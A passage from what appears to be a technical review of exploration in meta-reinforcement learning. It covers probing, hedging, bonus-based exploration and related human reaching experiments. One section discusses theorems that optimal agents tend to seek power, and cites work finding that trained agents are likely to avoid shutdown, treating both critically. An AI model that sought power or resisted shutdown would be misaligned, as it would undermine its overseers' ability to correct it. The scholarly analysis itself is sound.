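Zintgraf and colleagues also tested VariBAD on six tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In three of them, an ant, a two-legged "half-cheetah" or a humanoid has to run either forward or backward, so there are only two possible goals. In the other three, a half-cheetah has to run at an unknown speed, an ant has to reach an unknown location, and the physical properties of a walker's body vary.

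Only VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode. VariBAD earned more reward than RL² on five of the tasks and about the same on the half-cheetah speed task. In several tasks it performed nearly as well as a policy that received the task as input. PEARL did well only from the third episode on. In the half-cheetah direction task, it sometimes ran the wrong way for an entire episode because it had sampled the wrong goal. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PEARL, which is designed to perform well after several episodes.

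These results provide less evidence about exploration than the gridworld results do. The agent receives informative rewards throughout, so a few steps in either direction show which of the two is correct. An agent that guesses first therefore loses little, and it can nearly match a policy that knows the direction without searching especially well. The hard part is controlling the body. Also, nobody has computed the Bayes-optimal return for these tasks.

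On Meta-World, a benchmark with a simulated robot arm, the target location is hidden. The table gives success rates in percent. The figures for the other methods come from the benchmark's creators, who allowed ten episodes of adaptation.

| Method | Episodes | Reach | Push | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 10 | 48 | 74 | 12 |
| PEARL | 10 | 38 | 71 | 28 |
| RL² | 10 | 45 | 87 | 24 |
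| VariBAD | 1 | 100 | 100 | 29 |

(MAML learns starting weights that a few steps of gradient descent can adapt to a new task.) The 29% for picking and placing is an average over 20 VariBAD agents, of which 6 learned the task and 14 learned nothing. Zintgraf and colleagues suspect that these 14 did not explore enough during meta-training to discover how adapting could increase their reward, which is a failure of meta-exploration. Longer episodes helped somewhat.

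### Does efficient search count as probing?

VariBAD's search of the gridworld fails the strict test for probing. The agent can learn about a cell only by entering it, so every useful step is also the right step for some goal that is still possible.

The same goes for the choice to leave the bottom row and the right-hand side for the second episode. It takes planning, but it doesn't slow the search in the first episode, because the agent still checks a new cell at every step after the first. On the semicircle, too, each move along the arc brings the agent closer to a place where the target might be.

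These agents differ from posterior sampling in the order of their steps. Posterior sampling may cross the same part of the grid several times, while VariBAD rarely does. This is good evidence that VariBAD uses what it has already seen. It is weaker evidence that the agent values information for later decisions, because a simple rule such as "go to the nearest cell you haven't checked" would also produce an efficient first episode. Such a rule has more trouble explaining the four agents that left exactly the right cells for the second episode. A clear test of probing needs an environment in which the agent must give up reward to gain information, and VariBAD does much worse in that setting.

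### Larger mazes and planning with a learned belief

Najar, Hasani and colleagues (October 2026) show in *METTA* that even remembering where one has searched can be difficult in a larger environment. They tested agents in a 7 × 7 maze with a reward only at the goal, which was at least a 10-cell walk from the start. Each task lasted ten episodes of up to 500 steps.

METTA has two kinds of memory. Within an episode, it uses a small network whose weights change slightly after every observation. At the end of each episode, it stores a summary, and it can later look up all earlier summaries. Najar and colleagues compared METTA with two transformer-based agents, TrMRL (2022) and ECET (2025), after 1.5 million steps of training.

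| Agent | Share of the maze visited | Overlap between consecutive episodes | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| METTA | 0.45 | 0.79 | 195 |
| ECET | 0.25 | 0.94 | 427 |
| TrMRL | 0.33 | 1.00 | 373 |

The overlap is the number of cells visited in both episodes divided by the number visited in either, excluding the starting cell. TrMRL's score of 1.00 means it visited the same cells in every episode. An agent that ignored its earlier episodes and chose actions without randomness would also visit the same cells every time.

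Low overlap isn't always good, however, because an agent that has found the goal should return to it by the same short route, which gives an overlap of 1. The ideal score is therefore above 0, and the measure would be more informative if it covered only the episodes before the agent first reaches the goal. TrMRL's high number of steps suggests that it was mostly repeating failed searches. METTA repeats itself less, but Najar and colleagues did not compare it with a Bayes-optimal search of the maze.

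VariBAD also learned more slowly than METTA here. Najar and colleagues think this is because sparse rewards provide only weak evidence for updating the belief. But in principle every empty cell is evidence, as the gridworld maps show. The slow learning may instead come from meta-training, where an agent that seldom reaches the goal gives the decoder few rewards to learn from.

de Vries, He and colleagues (2026), in *VariBASed*, added planning to a learned belief. Before each action, their agent simulates several possible futures, updating the belief within each one. It favors futures with high predicted rewards and trains its policy to imitate the resulting choices. Updating the belief inside the simulation matters, because a planner that kept it fixed would see no benefit in finding anything out. According to de Vries and colleagues, an earlier extension of VariBAD with planning did keep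 it fixed.

The experiment used a close copy of the VariBAD gridworld with random starting cells, six episodes of 10 steps and a reward that shrinks with time. Planning budgets ranged from 8 simulated futures of one step each to 32 futures of four steps each. Across 30 training runs per setting, agents with larger budgets did significantly better, and those with smaller budgets did not reach optimal performance. Because the number of futures and their length increased together, the results don't show whether more futures, longer futures or both helped.

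More planning made the results slightly worse on a second task, where the agent searches for the highest point of an unknown function and has no location of its own. De Vries and colleagues suggest that using fewer simulations adds noise, which keeps the agent from settling too early on a poor policy. The result also fits the difference between the two tasks, since looking several steps ahead is most useful when the agent has to walk to the places it wants to check.

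Their RL² baseline did not learn at all, and they acknowledge that poor tuning may be the reason. That seems likely, because RL² came very close to the Bayes-optimal return on the original grid. The experiment therefore shows that planning helps this particular agent, but not that planning is necessary to learn the same search.

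## Paying for information: when agents learn to probe and when they do not

Meta-trained agents can learn to probe, at least when the probe is a single action. Wang and colleagues showed this in 2016 with an 11-armed bandit. One of the first ten arms is the target and gives a reward of 5, while the other nine give 1. The eleventh arm gives a tenth of the target's number, so a reward of 0.3 means that the target is arm 3. The target changes between tasks, and each task lasts five pulls.

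Before an agent knows the target, its expected reward is 0.55 from the eleventh arm and 1.4 from each of the others. Pulling the eleventh arm first therefore gives up 0.85 on average, but it reveals the target, so the agent can collect 5 on each of the remaining four pulls, for an average total of 20.55. An agent that instead tries the ordinary arms one by one and stays with the target once it finds it averages a total of 11.

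The trained network learned the better strategy. It pulled the eleventh arm once at the start and then pulled the target every time. Thompson sampling had the correct goal distribution but still searched among the ordinary arms. UCB did worse still because it tried every arm once, even if it had already found the target.

An agent that knew the target would never pull the eleventh arm, so the network's behavior meets the first condition of the strict test for probing. Wang and colleagues did not train another network with an uninformative eleventh arm, which would have tested the second condition. But the network pulled this arm exactly once and always first, which an agent exploring at random would not do.

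### An oracle that RL² consults but does not reliably use

In 2025, Kuo and colleagues gave their agents almost the same task, and RL² did not solve it. Their "oracle bandit" has the same payouts but allows six pulls. The best policy pulls the oracle arm once and the target arm five times, for an average total of 25.55, or 22.04 with their discount factor of 0.95. Searching among the ordinary arms instead would average 14.4 without discounting.

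The two agents compared have the same basic network. A recurrent layer of 256 units feeds a "bottleneck" of 16 numbers, which the policy uses to choose actions. In RL², reward trains the whole network. The other agent also has decoders, much like VariBAD's, that predict the next observation and reward. Prediction errors train its recurrent layer and bottleneck, and reward trains only its policy.

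The predictive agent learned the optimal policy. RL² learned to give up reward for information by pulling the oracle arm first, but it did not use the answer consistently. This happened even though training on this task ran for three million updates, at least ten times as many as on any other task.

The main difference from the 2016 task is how the network receives the answer. Wang and colleagues gave each possible payout its own input, so payouts of 0.3 and 0.4 activated different inputs and the network only had to connect each input with an arm. Kuo and colleagues supplied the payout as a single number, so their network had to turn differences of 0.1 into ten choices, while the same input also carried payouts of 1 and 5.

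This may not fully explain the different results, because the two groups also used different networks, discount factors and training settings. The comparison between Kuo and colleagues' own agents is better controlled. To predict what arm 3 will pay after the oracle has paid 0.3, a network has to learn how the two payouts are related, and it can learn this even from pulls of the wrong arm. RL² has to learn the same relationship from reward alone.

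### Listening for a tiger

Kuo and colleagues also tested both agents on the Tiger problem, a classic exercise in acting on uncertain information. One door hides a tiger and the other a treasure. Opening the treasure's door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen for a hint about where the tiger is, which gives a reward of −1. Hints are right 80% of the time in an easier version and 70% in a harder one.

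If the agent believes with probability $b$ that the treasure is behind a certain door, opening that door earns on average

$$10b-100(1-b)=110b-100$$

This is positive only if $b$ is above 10/11, or about 0.91. With 80% accuracy, a single hint raises $b$ from 0.5 to 0.8, and opening the door would still lose 12 on average. A second hint that agrees raises $b$ to 0.94, and opening the door would then gain 3.5 on average. With 70% accuracy, the agent needs at least three more hints for one door than for the other. Listening is a clear case of probing, since an agent that knew where the tiger was would never listen.

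In a dynamic version, the tiger switches doors with probability 0.1 at every step, so hints become less reliable as they age. Both agents came close to the Bayes-optimal return when the tiger was stationary, and when it moved and hints were 80% accurate. When the tiger moved and hints were 70% accurate, only the predictive agent came close.

The "latent goal cart" extends the comparison to continuous movement. A cart moves along a line toward a hidden goal at +1 or −1, and its reward at each of 30 steps is the negative of its distance from the goal, plus random noise. At the midpoint both goals are equally far away, so the agent cannot tell from the reward which one is correct. At position $x$ the two possible distances differ by $2|x|$, so the agent learns faster as it moves away from the middle. Both agents came close to the optimal return. But every move away from the middle leads toward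 one of the goals, so the task does not require probing in the strict sense.

### What the two agents remember

Kuo and colleagues used the translation method of Mikulik and colleagues in both directions to compare each agent's memory with the correct belief. The table gives the mean squared errors for the bottleneck, multiplied by 100.

| Task | RL² to belief | Predictive agent to belief | Belief to RL² | Belief to predictive agent |
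|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary tiger, 80% accuracy | 0.08 | 0.31 | 8.04 | 2.92 |
| Stationary tiger, 70% accuracy | 0.09 | 0.30 | 4.51 | 2.97 |
| Moving tiger, 80% accuracy | 0.04 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 1.78 |
| Latent goal cart | 2.35 | 0.24 | 30.51 | 13.16 |
| Oracle bandit | 6.45 | 0.08 | 51.29 | 2.33 |

Kuo and colleagues emphasize the last two columns, where the predictive agent has smaller errors on every task, and conclude that its memory is closer to the minimal belief. But as with the two-armed bandit, RL² earned nearly optimal returns on the first four tasks despite large errors in this direction.

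The first two columns better explain the failure in the oracle bandit, because they show how much of the belief can be recovered from the bottleneck. By this measure, RL² did at least as well as the predictive agent in the three Tiger tasks in the table, but far worse in the oracle bandit. If the error is an average over the ten arms, always treating them as equally likely, without using the bottleneck, would give an error of at most 9. RL²'s average was 6.45, although it varied a lot between training runs. The policy acts only on the bottleneck, so it often lacked the information it had given up reward to get.

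Predictive training alone did not fix this. Kuo and colleagues also penalize changes in the belief, as VariBAD does. When they removed this penalty, the error in translating to the belief in the oracle bandit rose from 0.08 to 24.4, higher than the error for RL².

They also tested whether the predictive agent copes better with changes to the task. In one test, they ran agents trained on the moving tiger with 70% accuracy on the version with 80% accuracy, without further training. The predictive agent averaged −15.94, which Kuo and colleagues describe as near-optimal, and RL² averaged −25.56.

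This may mean only that the predictive agent was better at leaving the doors closed, not that it made better use of the hints. An agent that listened at every step and never opened a door would earn between −15.7 and −17.4, assuming discounted returns and episodes of 30 to 40 steps.

In the other test, agents first trained on oracle bandits whose target was always among arms 1 to 5, then continued training with targets among arms 6 to 10. The predictive agent learned the new targets significantly faster. The weights kept changing during this second phase, so the result shows faster retraining, not faster adaptation within a task.

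### A mountain that most agents never climb

An untrained agent that acts at random pulls the oracle arm about once in eleven pulls and listens for the tiger about once in three steps, so both agents had plenty of chances to learn what these actions do. In their 2021 paper on HyperX, an extension of VariBAD, Zintgraf and colleagues studied probes that take several steps.

In Treasure Mountain, the treasure is somewhere on a circle of radius 1, and the agent starts at the bottom of the circle. A round mountain of radius 0.5 sits in the middle. The agent can observe the treasure's coordinates only from the mountaintop. It has 100 steps and can change each of its own two coordinates by up to 0.1 per step. It receives a reward of 10 for each step near the treasure and a penalty of about 5 for each step elsewhere, plus up to 0.5 more if it is on the mountain.

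A rough calculation shows that the agent reaches the treasure after about 18 steps on average if it climbs the mountain first, and after at least 25 if it searches along the circle. Each step saved is worth 15 points, so climbing gains about 100 points, while the extra penalties on the mountain total only 2 or 3.

RL² and VariBAD searched the circle for the treasure in all ten training runs and never learned to climb the mountain. The agent of Humplik and colleagues, which learns its belief from the true treasure location during training, also learned only to search. HyperX climbed the mountain in all ten runs.

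Zintgraf and colleagues call the missing ingredient meta-exploration, trying out different ways of exploring during meta-training. Searching and climbing are both ways of exploring within a task, and the agent has to try both during meta-training to learn which is better. It also has to climb often enough to learn what the coordinates at the top mean.

### When the exact belief is not enough

Another experiment separates meta-exploration from the problem of learning a belief. Zintgraf and colleagues changed the half-cheetah task so that the simulated runner gets no reward for speed, only a small penalty for effort, until it is more than 5 units from the start. The rewarded direction is forward or backward with equal probability, and the agent has 200 steps. The best policy is to run far enough in one direction to find out whether it is the rewarded one, and to turn around if it is not.

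The exact belief is easy to compute here. Both directions have probability 1/2 until the agent receives its first reward from outside the central zone, which reveals the correct direction. Zintgraf and colleagues gave an agent this belief as an input, so it only had to learn how to act on it. They also tried adding bonuses for new situations during training.

| Agent | Average return |
|---|---|
| VariBAD | −1.1 |
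| RL² | −0.7 |
| E-MAML | −0.4 |
| ProMP | −0.4 |
| Humplik and colleagues' method | −0.1 |
| PEARL | −0.1 |
| HyperX | 819.6 |
| Exact belief, no bonus | −3.0 |
| Exact belief, bonus for new beliefs | −3.6 |
| Exact belief, bonus for new positions | 639 |
| Exact belief, bonus for new hyper-states | 824 |

(E-MAML and ProMP are related to MAML and adapt by gradient descent.)

Even the agent with the exact belief did no better than the others without a bonus, because it never left the central zone and so never found out that running further could earn reward. The task does not test for probing, since running in either direction is correct for one of the two goals, but the result shows that an agent can fail even when it does not have to learn inference.

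The last two rows show why it matters what the bonus rewards. Agents with a bonus for new positions left the central zone, but if they went the wrong way, they came back to the middle and stayed there. With a bonus for new hyper-states, the agent again gets a bonus for exploring the far side once it knows that the reward must be there, because it has rarely been at those positions with that belief.

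The same pattern appeared in a gridworld with three rooms. A goal worth 1 in the middle room unlocks a goal worth 10 in one of the outer rooms, which unlocks a goal worth 100 back in the middle room. VariBAD stayed at the first goal. With a bonus for visiting new positions, it reached the second but did not search the middle room again, because that room was no longer new. Only HyperX found the third goal.

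### Why training can discourage a useful probe

In Treasure Mountain, climbing first is far better than searching, and the agent gives up almost nothing extra to climb. Climbing first is still hard to learn because a probe brings no benefit until the agent can use the result, and the agent can't practice using the result until it probes. Liu and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem.

The sign example shows how it works. Suppose that A and B are equally likely, so that guessing takes 8 steps on average. During training, the agent reads the sign with probability $x$. After reading it, the agent goes where the sign points with probability $u$ and to the other end otherwise. A trip that includes the sign then takes $2+4u+12(1-u)=14-8u$ steps on average, and the overall average is

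$$C(x,u)=8(1-x)+x(14-8u)=8+x(6-8u)$$

An untrained agent ignores what the sign shows, so $u=1/2$. Reading the sign then takes 10 steps in total, 2 more than guessing, so training makes the agent read it less often. Reading takes fewer steps than guessing only when $u$ is above 3/4. Training also increases $u$, but only through the tasks in which the agent reads the sign.

The agent learns to read the sign only if $u$ passes $\tfrac34$ before $x$ falls to zero. If training adjusts both probabilities by gradient descent at the same rate, $x$ changes in proportion to $8u-6$ and $u$ in proportion to $8x$, so $x^2-(u-\tfrac34)^2$ stays constant. When $u$ starts at $1/2$, the agent must therefore initially read the sign in more than a quarter of tasks to learn to read it. If it starts at one fifth, it has stopped reading the sign by the time $u$ reaches 0.6, and neither probability changes after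 that. A real network has many more parameters, but it can get stuck in the same way.

Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, demonstrated the problem with a bandit in which one arm always gives a reward of 0.5 and the others give 0 on average, though some give much more. Over 100 pulls, the best strategy is to try the other arms and then stay with the best one. Four of five RL² agents learned to pull only the arm with the guaranteed reward, for a total of 50, while Thompson sampling earned 123.3. When Norman and Clune reduced the guaranteed reward to 0, RL² did well, even though this version offers less reward. The agents could now explore without giving up a guaranteed reward, so they got the practice they needed.

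Norman and Clune's second environment is a dark grid with rewards at hidden locations, each drawn uniformly between −4 and 2. Visiting a new location therefore yields −1 on average. One in three rewards is positive, and the positive ones average 1, so being able to return to them adds an expected 1/3 per later visit. Exploring increases total reward only if the agent reliably returns more than three times. RL² and VariBAD learned to hardly move and earned 0.2 over ten episodes, compared with 2.0 for their own method. When all the rewards were between 0 and 2, RL² and VariBAD explored and did reasonably well.

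According to Norman and Clune, longer training does not help agents that have settled into this behavior, which makes the problem different from ordinary sparse reward. In the half-cheetah task, the agents had no evidence about what lay outside the central zone, but in the dark grid they had correct evidence that exploring was bad for an agent that did not yet know how to use what it found.

Rentschler and Roberts avoided this trap by training on randomly chosen actions, which continue to include exploration even when exploring does not yet pay.

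### Bonuses that fade and losses that predict

HyperX makes probing more attractive for a while. During meta-training, the agent receives

$$r+\lambda_h\,r^{\text{hyper}}+\lambda_e\,r^{\text{error}}$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward. The bonus $r^{\text{hyper}}$ is high for hyper-states that are new to the agent. To measure this, HyperX trains one network to copy the outputs of another network with fixed random weights. The copy is good for hyper-states that the agent has often visited and poor for new ones, so the size of the mismatch serves as the bonus. The other bonus, $r^{\text{error}}$, is high where VariBAD's decoder makes bad predictions. It is needed because the belief means little early in training, and a new belief is then not worth seeking out.

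In Treasure Mountain, HyperX first explored along the circle. Then it discovered the summit, where the decoder made large errors, and stayed there, which lowered its return. It later learned to go from the summit to the treasure. With $r^{\text{hyper}}$ alone, it learned only to search the circle. With $r^{\text{error}}$ alone, it learned to climb in seven of ten runs.

In the simple model of the sign, a bonus worth more than 2 steps would make the agent read the sign more often from the beginning. Zintgraf and colleagues reduce $\lambda_h$ and $\lambda_e$ during training, so that by the end only the ordinary reward counts. HyperX is therefore still trained toward the Bayes-optimal policy. For example, if the goal is A with probability 0.9, guessing is faster on average than reading the sign, so the agent should learn to skip the sign as the bonus fades.

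This only works if the agent has learned to use the information by the time the bonus is gone. In Norman and Clune's dark grid, HyperX moved around more than RL² and VariBAD, but mostly through places it had already visited. It did not learn to go back for the rewards it found, and it earned −0.2.

Predictive losses also leave the policy's objective unchanged. They help the agent learn what an observation means, as in the oracle bandit, but do not reward it for seeking the observation out. This explains why Kuo and colleagues' predictive agent succeeded while VariBAD, with similar training, never climbed the mountain. A few random pulls were enough to reveal the oracle's answers, but reaching the summit takes about nine steps in the right direction.

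### Letting the agent explore for free

A more direct way to protect exploration is to leave the rewards from early episodes out of the training objective. *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Stadie, Yang and colleagues, 2018) does this with E-RL², a modified version of RL². The network still receives the rewards from the first episodes of each task as inputs, but training sets them to zero when it computes the return.

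"Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning" tests E-RL², a variant of RL² designed to explore better, on Krazy World, a gridworld in which the effects of the tiles change from task to task. Some tiles give reward, others kill the agent or make it slide, and the agent has to find out which are which. RL² usually found one rewarding tile and then stopped exploring. E-RL² had the best final score of all the methods compared, although its results varied a lot early in training.

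In the model of the sign, the 2-step detour no longer counts, so reading the sign is worthwhile whenever $u$ is above 1/2. Training then no longer pushes an untrained agent away from the sign, but it doesn't push the agent toward it either, and an agent that seldom reads the sign learns slowly.

Liu and colleagues found that E-RL² can still get stuck for this reason. In their environment with buses and a map, the agent has one unscored episode to explore and one scored episode to reach a goal. There are four possible goals, and a bus stops near each one. After a million training steps, E-RL² walked to the goal without reading the map or trying the buses. VariBAD learned more slowly and reached the same return.

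Their own method, DREAM, solves the task by training two policies separately. During meta-training, each task has an identity number. An encoder turns this number into a short code $z$, and the exploitation policy learns to act with $z$ as an input, so it gets practice at using the information before anyone has learned to find it. A penalty on the amount of information in $z$ removes everything that does not help to earn reward. The exploration policy then learns to find out $z$, with the reward

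$$r_t^{\text{exp}}=\mathbb E_z\big[\log q(z\mid\tau_{:t+1})-\log q(z\mid\tau_{:t})\big]-c$$

where $q$ is a decoder that guesses $z$ from what the agent has seen so far, and $c$ is a small cost per step. An observation earns a reward if it makes the correct code more probable.

DREAM read the map and then took the right bus. In a version without the map, it tried the four useful buses and ignored the unhelpful gray ones. In a 3D environment with camera images, it was the only method tested that learned to read a sign. Liu and colleagues prove that, at its optimum, DREAM gets the same return in the scored episodes as an agent told the task in advance, if the exploration episode is long enough to find out everything relevant.

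That goal differs from that of the Bayes-optimal policy for a task in which every step counts. Neither E-RL² nor DREAM has to weigh the reward lost during exploration against the later benefit, so both would read the sign even at $p=0.9$. This is fine if reward lost during exploration doesn't matter, for example in a simulator. Beck and colleagues note that a free exploration period lets an agent take more risks, but that training is wasted when those risks go wrong.

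Norman and Clune's method, First-Explore, also trains one policy to explore and another to exploit, but it accounts for the reward lost while exploring at a later stage, after training. During training, it rewards the explorer if the next exploitation episode goes better than the earlier ones. It then tests how many exploration episodes give the highest total reward, with that loss included. On the bandit with a sure arm, it earned 127.7, more than Thompson sampling, and on the dark grid it explored for two of the ten episodes.

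First-Explore can therefore decide not to explore at all, but it cannot find a way to explore that loses less reward, because the explorer ignores its own losses. It also switches to exploitation after the same number of episodes in every task, even if it finds what it needs right away. Norman and Clune warn that ignoring losses could be dangerous outside a simulation. For example, a robot cook learning a recipe might damage the kitchen because penalties have little effect on how it explores.

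### Information for its own sake

A bonus for information can also lead an agent to identify its task and then not act on what it has learned. Zintgraf and colleagues tested the bonus from another method, MetaCURE, on the half-cheetah task. This bonus rewards observations that help to identify the task. The agent ran to the edge of the central zone, where it would find out which direction was right, but had no reason to go further, and it scored −0.3. Adding the bonus for new hyper-states raised the score to 811, because the agent then also explored what it could do once it knew the direction.

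DREAM's exploration reward is also a bonus for information, but only for information that the exploitation policy has learned to use. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) study agents that have no task reward. The ideal reward for a new observation $s_t$ is the information it gives about $\theta$, written $I(s_t;\theta\mid h_t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the unknown properties of the environment and $h_t$ for the history so far. This is usually too hard to compute, so they ask whether the prediction errors of a pretrained sequence model can replace it.

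The simplest candidate is surprise, a reward for observations that the model thought unlikely. They show that its expected value is

$$I(s_t;\theta\mid h_t)+H(s_t\mid h_t,\theta)$$

The second term is the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew everything about the environment. An agent that seeks surprise can therefore collect reward forever by watching a screen of random noise. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward computed from finitely many of the model's predictions matches the true information gain in every environment where actions change the state. In a simpler setting, where the result of an action does not depend on the current state, one of their rewards comes arbitrarily close to the true information gain over long trajectories.

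Even with a perfect measure of information, such an agent would read the sign whenever $p$ is below 1, no matter how long the detour, so it would not be Bayes-optimal for that task.

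## Keeping several goals within reach: the evidence on hedging

An agent has to make a detour to read the sign, but at the junction it gets the information without seeking it out and only has to choose where to be when that happens.

### Where to be when the news comes

Suppose the agent learns the goal after step $k$ whatever it does, and nothing it sees or earns before then depends on the goal. It has to choose its first $k$ actions without knowing the goal, which means choosing a path to some position $s_k$. Let $V_g(s)$ be the highest return that an agent in position $s$ can still earn if it knows that the goal is $g$. With deterministic movement and no discounting, the best path maximizes

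$$\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} r(s_t,a_t)\;+\;\sum_g b(g)\,V_g(s_k)$$

The first term is the reward the agent collects on the way to $s_k$. In the second, $b(g)$ is the probability that the agent will be told the goal is $g$. Once told, it can do as well as any agent that starts from $s_k$ knowing the goal.

In the junction example $k=3$, and every path takes 3 steps before the news, so the paths differ only in the second term. That term is $-2$ at the junction, $-4$ at the start and $-(5-4p)$ on the road one step short of A. The totals are 5, 7 and $8-4p$ steps, as before.

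If the agent already knows the goal, $b(g)$ is 1 for that goal and the second term is $V_g(s_k)$. The formula then describes an ordinary path to that goal, split at step $k$, and the best path is the direct one.

If the news never comes, the agent has to settle on one plan $\pi$ for all the goals, and the second term shrinks:

$$\max_\pi\sum_g b(g)\,V_g^\pi(s)\;\le\;\sum_g b(g)\,V_g(s)$$

Here $V_g^\pi(s)$ is the return of plan $\pi$ when the goal is $g$. From the junction, the best single plan takes $6-4p$ steps on average instead of 2, which makes this route one step longer than the direct road. Even a short delay can remove the advantage of hedging. If the news comes after step 4, the agent does best to go to the junction and take one more step toward A, which takes $7-2p$ steps on average. This equals the direct road's average at even odds and is longer at any higher $p$.

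### The same average in the theory of power-seeking

An average of this kind is also central to a theory about whether AI systems would tend to seek power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For reward functions $R$ drawn from a distribution $\mathcal D$, they define the power of a state as

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V_R^*(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

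where $V_R^*(s,\gamma)$ is the best discounted return from $s$ under $R$. They subtract $R(s)$ because the agent cannot influence the reward for where it already is, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If the reward of each state is an independent draw between 0 and 1, a dead end has power 1/2. A state from which the agent can pick the better of two places to stay has power 2/3, the expected maximum of two draws.

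Apart from the subtraction and the rescaling, this is the second term of the hedging formula with $\mathcal D$ in place of the belief. Both quantities depend heavily on the distribution. Turner and colleagues note that a dead end has the most power if $\mathcal D$ puts all the reward there. Similarly, at $p=0.9$ the spot near A is closer to the goal on average than the junction is, at 1.4 steps compared with 2.

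A hedging agent is uncertain about its goal and acts to raise its average reward across the goals it considers possible, whereas each agent in the theorems of Turner and colleagues knows its reward function and maximizes only that. $\mathcal D$ can represent an outside observer's uncertainty about which reward function the agent has. If the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another, swapping the rewards of matching states turns any reward function that favors the smaller set into one that favors the larger. The larger set is therefore favored under at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the smaller one. In Pac-Man, for example, dying immediately leads to a single final state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open, so for most reward functions it is optimal for an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward to stay alive.

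The junction has the higher average for any $p$ below 3/4, yet an agent that knows the goal never goes there, whichever goal it is. Turner and colleagues also give an example of an environment where seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. An agent that hedges while it is uncertain may therefore have no tendency to keep its options open once it knows the goal.

The theorems also don't establish what a trained agent will do. They cover optimal policies in finite, fully observed environments, and an environment with a hidden goal is not fully observed. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) point out that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal, and they extend the argument to a wider class of decision-making procedures. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) shows that trained agents are likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This result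 assumes, among other things, that the agent learns a goal in training, that this goal is chosen at random from all those compatible with the training, and that the agent can't reach any training state from the new situation. Whether meta-training produces hedging is a separate question that requires an experiment.

### How psychologists separated hedging from averaging

The best experiments on hedging so far study human reaching. People who have to start reaching before they know which of two targets is correct often aim between them. This may be a hedge, since the hand gets closer to both targets while the person finds out more. But many researchers have interpreted it as a by-product of the brain preparing a movement for each target and carrying out a blend of the two. Both accounts predict the same movement when the two targets are close together and equally likely.

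In *Hedging Your Bets*, Haith, Huberdeau and Krakauer (2015) argued that people hedge between targets, using an experiment that varied how useful an intermediate reach would be. They trained ten people to start a reach on the last of four tones and shoot through a target on a circle. In 30% of trials, the target jumped by 45°, 90° or 135° between 150 and 550 milliseconds before the last tone. After 45° jumps, people's initial direction shifted gradually as they had more time to react. One typical subject aimed at the old target with less than 200 milliseconds to react, between the two targets with 200 to 350 milliseconds, and at the new target with more than 350. After 135° jumps, when an intermediate reach helps much less, the same subject switched abruptly at about 350 milliseconds. Six other people showed the same pattern when there were only two possible target positions, so uncertainty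 about where the target had jumped to was not the cause.

Reaches to nearby targets are also more alike, which might make them easier to blend. In a third experiment, eight people therefore reached for targets 45° apart, with and without virtual barriers between them. The barriers penalized intermediate movements but did not change the targets or the direct reaches to them. With the barriers, people switched abruptly, much as they had after 135° jumps.

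Haith and colleagues also built a model of the optimal movement. Its state combines the position of the hand with the log odds of the two targets, which makes it a hyper-state, and they solved it by working backward from the end of the movement. The best initial direction changes smoothly with the belief when the targets are close together, but abruptly when they are far apart. The match with the data is only qualitative, because the model has a single spatial dimension and the researchers set its parameters by hand. It also wrongly predicted that people would finish correcting for large target jumps sooner than for small ones. Penalizing some misses ten times as heavily as others improved the fit, but they acknowledge adding this afterwards.

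Wong and Haith (2017), in *Motor planning flexibly optimizes performance under uncertainty about task goals*, changed the speed of the reach rather than the targets. Sixteen people reached toward two targets, 15° to 60° apart, and the correct one lit up once the hand had moved about 4 centimeters. Slow reaches took 0.61 seconds on average and left time for a correction, while fast ones took 0.33 seconds. Slowing down to wait for the cue ended the trial. In a second experiment, ten people had to start within 400 milliseconds of first seeing the targets.

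| Experiment and hand speed (meters per second) | Success when aiming between | Success when aiming at one target | Share of reaches aimed between |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 0.20–0.30 | 74.5% | 48.3% | 75.6% |
| First, 0.40–0.50 | 34.9% | 44.7% | 15.7% |
| Second, 0.28–0.30 | 55% | 27% | 57% |
| Second, 0.36–0.38 | 27% | 40% | 31% |

People mostly aimed between the targets at speeds where this worked better than aiming at one of them, and mostly aimed at one target at speeds where it worked worse. If blending were automatic and people needed time to suppress it, the second experiment should have produced more intermediate reaches than the first, but if anything it produced fewer.

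This is close to the second condition of the strict test, that a behavior should stop when its payoff disappears. However, people chose which kind of reach to make, so the success rates may partly reflect differences between the people who chose each kind. Three of the sixteen people in the first experiment never aimed between the targets at any speed.

Alhussein and Smith (2021), in *Motor planning under uncertainty*, object for a different reason: demanding high speed may lead people to pick a target before they move. If so, the results show that people can avoid blending, but not what causes intermediate reaches when they occur. A better test would keep people aiming between the targets and measure something else about the movement.

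Nashed, Diamond and colleagues (2017), in *Grip force when reaching with target uncertainty provides evidence for motor optimization*, measured how hard people gripped an object while reaching with it. A robot pushed the object back toward the midline, more strongly the further it was to one side, so reaching for a target 30° to the left or right took a firm grip and reaching straight ahead took a light one. If people blended the two sideways reaches when the target was uncertain, they would go straight ahead with a firm grip. The eight people in the analysis went straight ahead with a light grip, no different from the one they used for a single target in the middle. They could in principle have blended two curved reaches that both began straight ahead, but Nashed and colleagues consider this unlikely.

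Alhussein and Smith tested cases where the two accounts predict opposite results. Sixteen people learned to resist a force that pushed one way when they reached for the left or right target and the other way when they reached for a central one. When the left and right targets then appeared together, people would apply the correction learned for the sides if they were blending, or the one learned for the center if they were planning a middle path. The forces they applied were much closer to the correction learned for the center. In another experiment, an obstacle blocked the direct path to one target, and people steered away from the obstacle, whereas blending would have steered their hands closer to it.

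The rival account still has defenders. Enachescu, Schrater and colleagues (2021), in *Action planning and control under uncertainty emerge through a desirability-driven competition*, propose that the brain computes a movement $\pi_j$ for each target and carries out the weighted sum

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(x)=\sum_j w_j(x)\,\pi_j(x)$$

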